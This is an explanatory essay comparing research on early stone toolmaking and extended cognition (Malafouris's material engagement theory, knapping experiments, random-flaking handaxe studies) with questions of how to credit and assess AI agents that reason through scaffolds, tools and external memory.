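# Stone tools, extended cognition and the assessment of AI agents that reason through tools, memory and scaffolds

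## What do stone toolmaking and AI agents have in common?

Knapping is making stone tools by striking a stone so that sharp pieces break off. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* gives evidence that human ancestors in Africa knapped continuously from about 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses a statistical method to estimate that knapping began earlier, about 3.9 million years ago. An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and reading the results.

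Most archaeologists have treated stone tools as evidence of thinking that happened in the maker's head, but a smaller group holds that the tools were part of the thinking. One of them, Malafouris, in *How does thinking relate to tool making?*, rejects the idea of a "brain-bound mind" that uses the body merely to carry out its ideas. A similar question now arises in testing AI agents. Testers usually want to measure the model's ability, but the model works through tools, stored notes and control software, and changing that surrounding software can change the score.

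### A knapper at work

The simplest technique, free-hand percussion, needs two stones. *4E cognition in the Lower Palaeolithic* (Wynn, Overmann and Malafouris, 2021) describes how the knapper holds one stone, the core, in one hand and strikes it near its edge with a hammerstone held in the other. A successful blow removes a thin flake. Even a large early flake measured only a few centimetres, but it could cut through tendon and meat, and the core was good for crushing bones for their marrow. Chimpanzees that crack nuts with stones also occasionally knock off sharp pieces by accident, but they ignore them.

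Knappers rely on a kind of break called conchoidal fracture, which happens in glass and in fine-grained stone such as flint. Parry, Dietrich and Bril (2014), in *Tool use ability depends on understanding of functional dynamics*, name four things that decide whether it succeeds:

- the angle of the core's edge, between the surface the knapper strikes (the platform) and the face the flake will come off, which should be about 70–80°;
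- the exact point where the hammerstone lands;
- the angle of the blow, about 40–50°;
- the kinetic energy of the hammerstone when it hits.

A hard enough blow will split a stone whatever the angles, but the knapper then has little control over the number and shape of the pieces. According to *Design and development of a sensorized hammerstone for accurate force measurement*, too much or too little force can crush the platform or make the flake break off short, and either fault makes the core harder to work.

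All this takes a long time to learn. In *How do stone knappers predict and control the outcome of flaking?*, Nonaka, Bril and Rein (2010) had modern knappers draw the outline of the flake they intended before they struck. Only those with extensive experience could reliably produce what they had drawn. Parry and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which knappers switched between hammerstones of different weights. Only the experts kept the energy of the blow constant. With a lighter hammer, they lengthened the swing and relied more on gravity, while less practised knappers used more muscle. When Parry and colleagues recorded arm movements, they found no particular combination of shoulder, elbow and wrist movements that went with success. The experts differed from the others in their control over the conditions of the strike.

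These results make it natural to describe the skill as a relation between body, hammer and core. But they don't show where the thinking happens, because the measurements would be the same if it all happened in a well-trained brain that kept close track of the stone.

The core also changes as the work goes on. Moore and Perston (2016), in *Experimental Insights into the Cognitive Significance of Early Stone Tools*, reduced 59 stones flake by flake, with the knapper aiming for the largest flake each time. On average, a flake removed about 14% of the core's remaining mass, so every blow left a noticeably different core for the next. Reti (2016), in *Quantifying Oldowan Stone Tool Production at Olduvai Gorge, Tanzania*, explains that a ridge left by one flake helps direct the force of the next blow, and that the old scar can serve as a new platform if the knapper turns the core over. In the simple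 flaking that Reti models, the knapper looks the core over after each blow to find the next usable edge, rather than following a fixed sequence.

### The four Es

4E cognition is a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science about how thinking relates to the body and its surroundings. The four Es are embodied, embedded, extended and enactive.

The claim that thinking is embodied means that the whole body, with its senses and ways of moving, shapes it. A knapper judges a core partly by its weight in the hand and by what a practised arm can do to it. The claim that thinking is embedded means that it depends on a particular physical and social setting. On this view, the knapper needs the core and the hammerstone, but they are not part of the thinking. Wynn and colleagues report that both claims have become commonplace, although scholars still argue over exactly what "embodied" means.

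The extended view goes further and holds that some outside resources are literally parts of a cognitive process. A standard example is a notebook that its owner consults so reliably that it does the job of memory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) takes this example from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers.

On the enactive view, thinking is an activity of brain, body and world together, rather than a calculation the brain performs on information it has taken in. Wynn and colleagues quote the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who writes that "thinking is interactions of brain and body with the world." A knapper's looking, turning and striking would then be the thinking itself, not signs of some other process behind them.

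Wynn and colleagues describe the extended and enactive claims as contentious, and this admission carries some weight because they favour the whole 4E approach themselves. Their example is reading, which nobody can do without a text. A critic can agree that reading needs a page and still deny that the page does any of the reading. Both sides also expect people to do worse when someone takes their notebooks away, so it is hard to test the embedded view against the extended view just by removing things.

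### An AI agent at work

The model in an AI agent is a trained neural network that takes in text and returns text. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while it is in use. The rest of the agent is the scaffold, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Many engineers call this a harness, and van Duijn and colleagues write "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model.

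*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the process for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold first builds a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, some facts about the computer it is running on and the user's request. It sends this to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a tool call, a request in text for some action, such as listing the files in a folder. The model cannot carry out the action itself, so the scaffold does it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies without a tool call.

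The prompt cannot grow indefinitely because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at one step, including its own reply. When a conversation with Codex passes a set length, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version, a process Bolin calls compaction. The model loses any details left out of that version unless the agent has external memory, which is information kept outside the model and its context window that the agent can read back later.

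A hypothetical software-repair agent has to fix an invoicing program that sometimes gets a total wrong by one cent. It has a notes file and a code runner that can edit the program, run it and return its output. The model first calls the code runner to run the program's tests, and three fail. It then proposes a change to the step that adds up an invoice. The scaffold makes the change and runs the tests again, and five fail. The model undoes the change and adds a line to the notes file: "Rounding at the adding-up step breaks refunds, so look at the tax step."

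Forty tool calls later, the conversation no longer fits in the context window, and the scaffold cuts the early part. The model's weights haven't changed, so without the notes file it could easily propose the same bad change again. The scaffold puts the earlier note from that file into the next prompt, the model turns to the tax step, and the tests pass.

The agent's loop resembles the knapper's in that each action affects the next. A blow changes the shape of the core, which limits where the next blow can go. When an agent edits a program or adds a note to a file, it changes the text on which the model's next reply depends. Neither the knapper's brain nor the model has to contain a complete plan beforehand.

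Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, compare an agent's stored memory to a shopping list. The list replaces the hard task of recalling every item with the easy one of recognising items on a page, without enlarging the shopper's memory. Similarly, the model can read in its notes file what went wrong forty steps ago instead of working it out again.

### Three separate questions

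The thinking system in the repair agent might be the model alone, the model together with the scaffold and the notes file, or all of these plus the program under repair. Van Duijn and colleagues treat where to draw this boundary as a choice of what to study, and point out that an ability missing from a bare model can appear once a scaffold is added. In their example, extra steps for reasoning and checking turned failed coordination into reasonable play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. This shows a difference in what the larger system can do, but the embedded and extended views differ on whether the larger system is also what thinks.

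Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company behind the Claude models, states that a test of "an agent" is a test of the harness and the model working together. SWE-bench Verified, a common test of software repair, gives an agent real fault reports from public projects. A repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. Because the grade depends on the repaired program, it would be the same whether the decisive step came from the model's training or from a line in a notes file.

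**Who or what should get the credit?** Suppose the repair agent fixes 60 faults out of 100 with its notes file and 45 without it. The model wrote the notes, an engineer came up with the notes file and wrote the instruction to use it, and the scaffold retrieved the right note at the right time. Crediting the 15 extra repairs to one of them requires a rule, and so does assigning blame when a repair does damage.

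Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone who believes that only the model thinks can still accept that the score belongs to the model and scaffold together. Someone who counts the notes file as part of the agent's mind may still want to know how much it contributed, if only to decide whether to improve the file or the model. Engineers can also leave the first question open. Zhou and colleagues, for example, are sympathetic to the idea that an agent's intelligence is not located in the model alone, but they do not commit to the stronger claims of the extended-mind tradition. They treat the line between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance.

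The questions matter first of all when people compare models. Suppose a second model, in the same scaffold, fixes 54 faults with the notes file and 50 without it. The first model leads by six with the notes and trails by five without them. Both comparisons are correct, but a league table that ranked the "best model" by only one of them would mislead readers.

Judging danger raises a different difficulty, because an assessor who asks whether a model could help someone break into computer systems needs to know what it could do when used skillfully, including with scaffolds that nobody has built yet. Elicitation is assessors' term for the work of getting a model to perform at its best, including designing scaffolds. Poor elicitation produces a low score that is falsely reassuring. Van Duijn and colleagues similarly point out that a model may fail a test because of the prompt's format or limits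 on its output rather than a lack of ability.

A body that approves an agent for use has to decide whether its approval covers the model alone or the model with its scaffold. Customers will use a particular model in a particular scaffold, and a later edit to the scaffold can change how the agent behaves even if the model stays the same. The body also has to interpret the results differently, taking repeated attempts into account. In Anthropic's example, an agent succeeds in 75% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is only about 42%, which is poor for a product that people rely on every day. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is about 98%, which matters if the task is a break-in, because one success may be enough.

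## What does material engagement theory claim about stone tools?

Material engagement theory is Malafouris's theory that thinking takes place in the interaction of brain, body and things. It places the boundary of a thinking system well outside the skull. If the theory is right, a flaked stone is a surviving part of somebody's thinking, not just evidence of it. The archaeologist Colin Renfrew published an essay towards such a theory in 2004, and Malafouris developed it in the 2013 book *How Things Shape the Mind*.

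### Tools as traces of plans

Until the 1970s most archaeologists took little interest in what toolmakers thought. They sorted early tools by shape into types such as choppers and scrapers, and studied how the types varied across time and space. Wynn and colleagues point out that the makers had no such categories. Nick Toth showed in 1985 that early knappers mainly wanted sharp flakes and only occasionally needed a heavy tool for crushing. A flaked core was often good enough for that.

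In a 1969 article, Ralph Holloway, who studied the brains of extinct human relatives, compared the standard shapes of stone tools to the products of a grammar and used them as evidence that their makers had language. Archaeologists later abandoned the tool types used at the time, so some of the standardisation may have come from how they classified the tools rather than from the tools themselves. Garofoli (2015), in *A Radical Embodied Approach to Lower Palaeolithic Spear-making*, reports another criticism, that a maker who can control a sequence of blows need not have the same control over a sequence of word parts in speech.

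The computer soon rivalled language as a model of the mind. In 1979 three independent papers, one of them by Wynn, treated stone tools as evidence about prehistoric minds. This became the usual approach in cognitive archaeology, the study of how human thinking developed. Wynn's later work with Malafouris is partly a criticism of Wynn's earlier work.

Much of the argument has been about handaxes, which are large cutting tools flaked on both faces, often symmetrical and shaped like a teardrop. Hominins (humans and their extinct close relatives) made them for more than a million and a half years, from Africa to Europe and China. Some archaeologists explain the regular shape by a "mental template", a standard form that the maker has in mind before striking the stone.

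*Lithic Analysis as a Cognitive Science* sets out a more detailed version of this approach, dividing the knapper's thinking into a project (such as hunting ibex in a valley some distance from the nearest quarry), an imagined object, and a mental representation of the steps for making it. The project determines which object and steps the knapper chooses. The stone limits what the knapper can do throughout the work, but the plan is in the knapper's head.

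Wynn and colleagues object that if thinking happens only in the head, none of it survives, and archaeologists can reach it only through a series of inferences, each of which adds a chance of error. That gives archaeologists a good reason to want a different theory, but it isn't evidence for one, because thinking may be hard to recover from stones precisely because it happened in brains that rotted away.

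Stout (2005) makes the more modest criticism that research on mental representations, despite real progress on the concepts behind tool use and the mental abilities of other primates, leaves out much of what goes into acting effectively. Researchers could fill this gap by studying perception and movement more closely, without concluding that the hammerstone is part of the mind.

### What the theory commits its supporters to

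One of the three commitments Wynn and colleagues list is that cognition is extended and enacted, meaning that thinking includes things outside the head and consists in what people do with them. They borrow a remark from the philosopher John Dewey to explain how a brain is "in" a body and a body is "in" the world. A person is not in a situation the way pennies are in a pocket. The pennies would be the same anywhere else, but nobody can describe what a person is doing without also describing the situation.

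The theory also holds that materials have agency, though Malafouris doesn't mean that stones have desires. The idea starts from affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers a particular animal. A sharp flake affords cutting to an animal with a thumb that can grip it, but not to a fish. Wynn and colleagues argue that a person's capacity to act is inseparable from what the situation allows, and conclude that agency belongs to the activity rather than to the person alone.

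Garofoli (2013), reviewing Malafouris's *How Things Shape the Mind*, gives the book's example of a potter at the wheel. The clay's properties constrain the potter's decisions as the pot takes shape. This shows that materials influence what people do, but it takes a further argument to show that people and materials share agency. A sailor also has to respond to the wind, and we don't usually credit the wind with part of the decision to turn.

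The theory's remaining commitment is that meaning arises in use, which Malafouris calls enactive signification. Wynn and colleagues contrast the noun "hammer", a tool designed and sold for a purpose, with the verb "to hammer", which means to pound one thing with another. The pounding probably came first, and people then came to see some stones as hammers and to notice which shapes and weights worked well.

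Cave art is a more ambitious example. In Garofoli's description of Malafouris's account, someone drew a curved line, the line brought to mind an animal's back, and people first learned to see pictures from such lines. Malafouris rejects the view that a painter pictured an animal and then copied the picture onto the wall. Both accounts end with the same painting, so we can't tell from the painting which is right.

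### Where the intention forms

Malafouris (2023) argues that the intention in toolmaking belongs to the process of making the tool rather than to the toolmaker. The usual view is that the maker has an intention, the hand carries it out, and the stone takes on the intended shape. The paper cited here, *Come si relaziona il pensiero alla produzione di utensili?*, is the Italian translation of *How does thinking relate to tool making?* (2021).

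Malafouris accepts that making a handaxe involves complicated intentions and decisions about size, symmetry and thickness. The disagreement is over where these intentions and decisions are located and when they form. Each blow changes the core and can reveal something new about the stone, for example that it breaks less cleanly than expected, so the knapper has to keep making decisions. Malafouris infers that the intention is partly made of stone, and that bodily acts and materials "generate rather than merely execute thought processes" (English abstract).

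This inference is the weakest step in the argument. A driver decides to brake on seeing a red light, but the light is not part of the decision. Knapping is a better case for Malafouris than the traffic light, because the knapper's earlier decisions shaped the surface of the core that now guides the next blow. Whether that makes the core part of the knapper's thinking depends on a general rule for what counts as part of thinking, such as Clark and Chalmers's parity principle, and the facts about knapping don't supply one.

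Malafouris also argues that the boundary of the mind moves with the action, and compares stone knapping to walking with a blind person's cane. Each tap of the cane on the pavement helps the person find the way forward, much as each blow on a core makes the next one possible. Malafouris borrows the sociologist Richard Sennett's contrast between a cell's wall, where things stop, and its membrane, where exchange takes place, and likens the edge of a cutting tool to the membrane. On this view, whether a hammerstone is inside or outside the mind depends on the particular body and the task it is doing.

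Third, Malafouris holds that thinking through and with things comes before thinking about them, both in evolution and in a person's development. We usually suppose that thinking is *about* things, which may be absent at the time. He coined the word "thinging" to cover thinking through, with and about things. *Mind and material engagement* (Malafouris, 2018) calls toolmaking "a way of thinking" and denies that it is the result of thinking already done.

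Part of the case for this order is that nobody can intend to open a door without knowing what doors do, and people learn that from doors. Malafouris suggests that hominins similarly got the idea of cutting from handling sharp edges, through exploration or by accident. This is a conjecture about events that left no record, but it is more plausible than the idea that somebody thought of cutting before encountering anything sharp.

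There is also some evidence from animals. In an experiment that Garofoli recounts and Malafouris uses in the 2013 book, macaques took two weeks to learn to pull in food with a rake. They then worked out, with no special training, that they could use the rake to fetch a longer one and reach the food with that. The connections in part of their brains had also changed. Practice with a tool had apparently given them a new way to solve problems.

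The door and rake examples support a claim about how abilities begin much more strongly than they support the claim that the stone is part of each intention. A macaque that reaches for the longer rake may be following a plan in its head, even if it could never have formed that plan without two weeks of raking. Malafouris even grants that a modern knapper's intention may seem complete before the first blow, and insists only that archaeologists can't assume this of early hominins.

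### How handaxes could have produced standards

Archaeologists have long disagreed over whether handaxes are symmetrical because their makers wanted them to be. Some attribute the shape to the type of stone and the mechanics of flaking, which would make symmetry a by-product. Others think the stone made little difference and the makers were following a template. Malafouris complains that both camps look for a mind behind the tool and argue only about how much of that mind the tool reveals.

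The usual case for the template treats handaxes as evidence of normativity, meaning that their makers already had standards for what a tool should look like, which allowed them to impose a form on stone. Wynn and colleagues report that Malafouris reverses this order, arguing that hominins began to develop standards of form by making and using large cutting tools over a very long time.

The reversal depends on skilled intentionality, an idea Malafouris takes from other philosophers. It is a practised person's responsiveness to the possibilities for action in a situation, and it doesn't require a picture of the goal. On his account, the makers of simple Oldowan flaked tools, about 2.6 to 1.7 million years ago, already had it. The Acheulean handaxe makers, from about 1.75 million to 300,000 years ago, had better control of their materials and more explicit standards. Those standards were part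 of the practice, much as a cook can tell that dough is wrong without comparing it to a mental image of correct dough. Malafouris sees no point at which creatures without mental representations gave way to creatures with them.

Ergonomics makes this easier to believe. John Gowlett and Wynn list six features that handaxes share, including a rounded grip, support for the cutting edge and control of thickness. Anyone cutting with a heavy handheld blade would have reason to prefer these features. Makers could have settled on a regular form by using many tools and keeping to what worked, and only later noticed that there was a right way to make one.

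The archaeological record is of limited help in choosing between the accounts. According to Garofoli, early Acheulean tools were roughly shaped and late ones more coherent and symmetrical. Either standards that grew out of long use or a gradual improvement in hominins' ability to handle spatial relations would produce that trend. In earlier work, Wynn gave the second explanation for the increase in symmetry. To support Malafouris over the older view, archaeologists would need evidence that changes in use came before changes in the makers' abilities, and the finished tools don't provide it. Gowlett, writing in the same collection as Malafouris, also stays closer to the traditional view and points to an "added value" in many handaxes beyond what the hand needs.

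### A working assumption

Some of the theory's claims are conclusions and others are starting points, and Malafouris's writing makes them easy to confuse. Wynn and colleagues make the distinction clear, saying that Malafouris invites readers to "suspend disbelief", draw the boundaries of cognition beyond the brain, and see what new insights follow. In the 2018 essay, the central claim appears as a question: what if we start by assuming that the mind has no location fixed in advance?

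An assumption of this kind can be useful without being true. This one has led archaeologists to study the grip of the hand, the weight of the tool and the order of the blows, all of which they can investigate by experiment. Malafouris also accepts that narrow boundaries suit some questions, and gives brain imaging as an example. A researcher who measures blood flow in the brain does not need to include the stone.

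Malafouris says in the 2021 article that he aims to open a discussion, not to get scholars to agree on what makes a process cognitive. But he ends it by asserting that there is no mind behind the tool, which is a strong claim about what minds are. His arguments support the modest position better. They show that an account of knapping is incomplete if it leaves out the stone, and that the idea of a template is less secure than it looked. They don't show any error in an account that places the knapper's decisions in the brain and the stone in the brain's surroundings.

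Malafouris fairly points out that brain scans haven't settled the matter. Certain brain regions become more active when people knap, but that correlation doesn't prove that the thinking is the brain activity. But by the same reasoning, the fact that a knapper's decisions change as the core changes doesn't prove that the core is part of the deciding.

### What expert knappers can predict

The drawing experiment by Nonaka, Bril and Rein is a good test of the theory because it recorded intentions before each strike, and the most experienced knappers reliably produced the flakes they had drawn.

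This is hard to reconcile with one of Malafouris's stronger statements, that no bodily movement in knapping can be foreseen, planned or controlled before the act. Before striking, the experts at least had an intention definite enough to draw, and they then carried it out.

Other researchers have also relied on the intention coming before the strike. *Stone toolmaking difficulty and the evolution of hominin technological skills* describes studies in which knappers marked the point they meant to hit, and researchers measured skill by the distance between the mark and the actual impact. It also reports that skilled knappers strike close to their marks. Measuring a miss makes little sense unless the knapper had been aiming at something. Malafouris could reasonably answer that marking a core is itself thinking with the stone, but this answer moves the intention to an earlier moment of handling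 and gives up the idea that it forms only in the strike.

Other results from the experiment fit Malafouris's view better. Nonaka, Bril and Rein found that knappers had to explore the core and the hammerstone closely to predict what a strike would do. They had to work out how the shape of the platform, the energy of the hammer and the size of the flake were related, and this relation differs from one core to the next. So the experts could not have made their drawings without seeing and handling the stone in front of them.

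Force alone does not explain the experts' advantage. Parry and colleagues compared the energy of blows from people with different amounts of training. Novices who had learned the basic techniques used about half as much energy as untrained people, and on average about as much as the intermediate and expert knappers. Knappers therefore seem to learn to control the force of a blow fairly early. The ability to predict a flake, which depends on reading the particular core, comes much later.

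Experts also don't seem to share a stored routine. Rein, Nonaka and Bril (2014), in *Movement Pattern Variability in Stone Knapping*, found that striking movements differed greatly from person to person, regardless of experience, and that the differences did not indicate how well people knapped. Even among knappers from the same social group, the movements overlapped only partly. This counts against the simple view that the brain stores and replays one correct sequence of movements, but it is compatible with a more flexible plan that specifies the result and not the exact movements.

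These experiments tested people who had grown up with pictures, schools and designed objects, and their intentions may differ from those of early hominins. Asking people to draw a flake also makes them form an intention they might not otherwise have formed. A knapper who can foresee the next flake may still have no template for the finished handaxe, so Malafouris could be wrong about the individual strike but still right about the template.

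*Knowledge vs know how* goes further in separating thought from action. It used a flake prediction task to compare the importance of technological understanding and accurate striking in making handaxes, testing learners at several stages against experts. The design assumes that the two can vary independently. Someone may understand which flake to remove and then miss. Anyone who holds that thinking and making are one process has to explain such misses, perhaps by saying that the understanding came from earlier strikes.

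### Plans in the head and limits in the brain

A defender of mental representations can accept nearly all the facts in Malafouris's account. Neuroscientists have a well-developed description of skilled movement in which the brain predicts the sensations a motor command will produce, compares them with sensory feedback, and corrects the next command. In this description, the stone continuously supplies information and the brain does the thinking. The description explains why experts need to handle the core, why they can foresee a flake, and why their arms move in different ways.

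Malafouris describes this account but rejects it, arguing that it can't explain how such a system arose from a body that moves and acts, or why hominins acted in such varied and flexible ways. But this objection is about how the ability to strike developed rather than how an expert strikes. Someone who believes in predictive brains can agree that years of hitting stones trained the predictions.

Garofoli gives Malafouris further support on this point by asking whether plans were necessary. The example is a set of wooden spears, about two metres long and more than 300,000 years old, that archaeologists found at Schöningen in Germany with the remains of twenty butchered horses. To make one, a hominin needed a handaxe to cut down a small tree, a flake to work the wood, and hammerstones to make the stone tools. Some researchers concluded that the makers planned all these steps in advance and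 reasoned abstractly.

Garofoli argues that the makers didn't need a detailed plan. They could have made handaxes and flakes for many purposes and had them ready when they found a suitable tree. Each step would then follow from what they could see and hold, and the same goes for making Acheulean stone tools. The tools therefore don't prove that their makers had detailed plans. But the makers may still have had them, so Malafouris needs a stronger argument to claim that no mind lay behind the tool.

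Garofoli's main criticism of the theory is that experience can reorganise a brain only within limits the animal is born with. Malafouris writes as though long engagement with stone could lead hominins from thinking through tools to thinking about their own thinking. In an experiment by Garofoli and others, capuchin monkeys took several thousand trials to learn to pick out a matching picture. Almost all then failed a harder task that required seeing that two pairs were alike because each contained matching items. One monkey succeeded, possibly by noticing how orderly the pictures looked. More practice with the same equipment could not give the others the capacity their brains lacked.

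If hominin brains had comparable limits, no amount of knapping would have been enough without genetic change. Garofoli doesn't conclude that the theory is false. Toolmaking may have favoured individuals whose brains could do more with tools, so that natural selection slowly loosened the limits. This is compatible with what Malafouris calls metaplasticity, in which brains and material culture change each other over time. Malafouris agrees that the brain matters and denies only that knapping can be reduced to what happens inside it. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the change came from practice and how much from selection.

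### From mind to self, and to AI

In *People are STRANGE*, Malafouris (2024) applies the theory to self-consciousness, asking how people became aware that their actions were their own. The acronym stands for a "Situated TRANsactional and GEnerative" process through which the human species and the human self form each other. Knapping is again an example, but Malafouris cautions that although a flaked stone shows that a body acted, it does not establish whether that body was aware of itself.

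*People Are STRANGE* (Malafouris, 2026) grew out of this work and extends the theory. Its second chapter outlines material engagement theory and reuses most of the section titles from the 2018 essay. A later chapter connects knapping with the sense of self through topics such as "Percussive Selves" and how learning to use tools might lead people to see themselves as objects.

The book's chapter "Digital Selves" has sections on digital subjectivity and on people who track themselves through data. None of the book's chapter or section titles mentions AI, although Malafouris thanks the participants in a 2024 conference on life, mind and "the Challenge of AI". The 2018 essay claims that material engagement has been central to human evolution from the earliest stone tools to the latest digital technology, but this claim is about people who use digital things. An AI agent that reads its own notes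 file is a different case, because the theory begins with a living body that learns by handling things, and a language model has no such body.

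## What can a finished product show about its maker's abilities?

An archaeologist who finds a handaxe did not see it being made. Someone assessing an AI agent may have only slightly more evidence, perhaps a repaired program and a passing test result. Both must infer the maker's abilities from the product, and both can easily assume that the maker used the same abilities they would have used.

### The least ability that would have been enough

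Archaeologists guard against this mistake by asking what minimum ability could have produced the object. Currie and Killin, in *From Things to Thinking*, call this a minimal-capacity inference, and other writers call it minimum competence. One of Currie and Killin's examples is a flute about 40,000 years old from Hohle Fels in Germany. Somebody scraped a vulture's wing bone smooth and made five finger holes in it, and cut marks near the holes suggest careful measuring. People don't develop such an instrument in one step, or take that much trouble over something they don't care about, so the makers had at least a tradition of making instruments, and music mattered to them.

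A finished product shows only a lower bound on its maker's abilities, because people can do much more than their surviving objects required. Hominins may have done their cleverest thinking about tracking animals or settling quarrels, which leaves no evidence in stone tools.

In 1989 Wynn and the primatologist William McGrew applied this reasoning to Oldowan tools and concluded that an ape's abilities were enough to make them. They accepted that the makers might have been cleverer in ways that left no trace, but argued that archaeologists should not assume behaviour for which they have no evidence. The best defence of this position is that Oldowan toolmaking lasted about 900,000 years with little change. If the makers had been capable of much more, some sign of it would probably have turned up.

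That argument turns a lower bound on ability into an estimate, but it needs a long record from many places. At Nadaouiyeh Aïn Askar in Syria, the oldest layers contain the finest handaxes. Over the next 225,000 years, the handaxes became less regular and flaking accidents became more common. Later knappers may have lost some know-how or had less need for good handaxes. An archaeologist who dug only the upper layers would underestimate what handaxe makers could do.

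### Weak links

To infer an ability from an object, archaeologists need what Currie and Killin call midrange theory, an account of how a past process leaves a particular kind of trace. For a handaxe, they may have to infer the order of the blows from the scars, the knapper's choices from the blows, a mental ability from the choices, and the abilities of a whole species from a few knappers. The risk of error that Wynn and colleagues point to, citing the linguist Rudolf Botha, grows quickly with each step. If a conclusion depends on five steps, and each has a 90% chance of being right provided the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is only 59%.

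Inferring mind from behaviour is often the weakest step. Wynn's early work relied on the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory of how children's thinking develops. When psychologists began to question that theory, his conclusions about stone tools lost their support too, although nobody had found anything new about the tools.

Current theories also differ on the minimum abilities needed to make the same handaxe. According to Currie and Killin, Gary Tomlinson holds that even a million years ago knappers needed little more than simple copying and trial and error. On this view, the symmetry came from a standard sequence of gestures, and nobody intended it. The archaeologist Peter Hiscock, by contrast, thinks knapping requires people to picture future actions and their results. Currie and Killin conclude that the main difficulty in this field is often that theories of the mind are too loose to settle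 what abilities an object required, rather than a shortage of objects. A low minimum may therefore reflect the archaeologist's theory more than the knapper's abilities.

### Choppers that nobody designed

An archaeologist also has to know which object the maker was trying to make. In 1971 Mary Leakey described the early stone tools from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania and sorted the cores by shape into side-choppers, end-choppers, polyhedrons and other types. If the makers intended each type, they had several designs in mind.

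Toth's *The Oldowan Reassessed* (1985) used knapping experiments to challenge this. If knappers mainly wanted the flakes, which Leakey had regarded largely as waste, then many of the "core tools" were what remained of the stone. The shape of such a core depends heavily on the shape of the original stone, so a knapper who wants only flakes can leave a chopper from one cobble and a polyhedron from another without having either shape in mind.

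The correction did away with the supposed designs, but striking a good flake still took skill. Toth credited the makers with more complex technical behaviour than anyone had recorded among apes. The archaeologist Hélène Roche, however, regards some cores flaked on both faces as deliberately shaped, which would make the flakes the by-product. It is hard to tell from a finished core which view is right, because either aim could have produced it.

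### Handaxes from random blows

Moore and Perston found a way to remove the knapper's plan but keep the skill. Before each blow, an experienced knapper marked every place on the core where a flake could be struck, and a random number generator chose one. The knapper then removed the largest possible flake from that place. The knapper could aim, choose a hammer and judge the force, but could not steer the core towards a shape.

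They used 29 river cobbles and 30 large flakes, and stopped working each one when it fell below a set weight. Recording the core after every blow gave them 1,115 core forms.

All 59 stones developed edges flaked on both faces. This happens because each flake leaves a scar whose edge can also be struck. A blow soon lands there by chance and removes a flake from the adjoining face. In the experiments that started from large flakes, the separate worked edges merged into one within 12 blows.

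Fifty-six of the core forms, from 26 of the stones, were long and flat enough to count as handaxes under the scheme that the archaeologist Glynn Isaac used for Olorgesailie, a site in Kenya. Eighteen blows removed flakes that looked "predetermined", as if the knapper had prepared the core to control the flake's shape. Wynn and the psychologist Frederick Coolidge had treated this kind of preparation, in a technique called Levallois, as evidence that Neanderthals had long-term working memory, which lets an expert recall stored knowledge quickly during a task. Wynn and Coolidge also hold that archaeologists must prefer a simpler explanation if it accounts for the same traces. Moore and Perston apply that rule to some of the traits on which the Levallois argument relies.

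However, the randomly made pieces were cruder than the best ancient ones. On average, the experimental handaxes were 71% as wide as they were long, compared with 57% at Olorgesailie. Moore and Perston acknowledge that they made no teardrop-shaped later Acheulean handaxes and no true Levallois cores. They also adopted the rule of always taking the largest flake for convenience, whereas early hominins often had other aims, such as trimming an edge.

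The count also needs care, because the 1,115 forms are successive stages of only 59 stones. The next blow could destroy a handaxe-like form, so archaeologists would find one only if a hominin had stopped at that stage, and stopping there could have been a choice.

The experiment shows that making a rough handaxe, or an occasional flake that looks predetermined, requires no plan beyond the next flake, though the hominins who made similar objects may still have planned further ahead. Moore and Perston suggest that how common a form is may be more informative than when it first appears, because hominins may have noticed a useful accident and learned to make it happen more often. About 5% of their core forms counted as handaxes, so random flaking would be a poor explanation for an ancient site where half the cores were handaxes.

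Later work by Ceri Shipton and colleagues (2018) supports the view that knappers made handaxes symmetrical on purpose. They had people copy drawings of handaxes in a chain, each person copying the previous person's drawing. Lopsided drawings became more symmetrical, but symmetrical ones became less so, which counts against the idea that human perception automatically produces symmetry. They also measured ancient tools and found that symmetry did not depend on how heavily a knapper had flaked the tool or on whether the flaking covered both faces. This is compatible with Moore and Perston's result, since random flaking can explain crude handaxes without explaining carefully balanced ones.

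### Did toolmakers have to copy one another?

Because stone tools stayed much the same for hundreds of thousands of years, many researchers have inferred that each generation copied its technique from the one before. Tennie, Premo and colleagues (2017) argue in *Resetting the null hypothesis* that researchers have assumed this copying instead of demonstrating it. A null hypothesis is the default that researchers keep until the evidence counts against it. The paper reports no experiment but proposes a different default, that early stone tools were "latent solutions".

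A latent solution is a behaviour that individuals can work out largely for themselves. Seeing others handle stones may draw a young hominin's attention to them, but it doesn't have to copy their actions. Tennie and colleagues compare early tools to beehives, which are complex and orderly although bees don't pass on the design by teaching or imitation. They would also expect latent solutions to change slowly, because each individual starts again with much the same abilities, whereas close copying allows improvements to build up.

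The Island Test, a thought experiment from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, makes the idea precise. A hominin grows up alone on an island and never sees a stone tool. It has suitable stone and a carcass whose hide is too tough for its teeth. If it makes a flake that looks just like an Oldowan one, such flakes are not evidence of copying.

Nobody can run this test on an extinct species. Tennie and colleagues suggest measuring the variation in chimpanzees' tools, such as termite-fishing probes, to learn how much to expect without close copying. Archaeologists could then look for stone tools that don't fit the pattern.

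The paper is right that the old default was circular. If archaeologists assume that all stone tools required copying, they can't use stone tools to find out when copying began. But the new default has a similar weakness. Tennie and colleagues admit that archaeologists have little idea which measurable features of a stone tool would reveal close copying, so the new default could go unrefuted just because nobody has a good test of it, which would be no reason to believe it.

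Stout (2010) had already proposed that cultural transmission and adaptation to local conditions could both help explain why Oldowan tools varied, without making either the default explanation.

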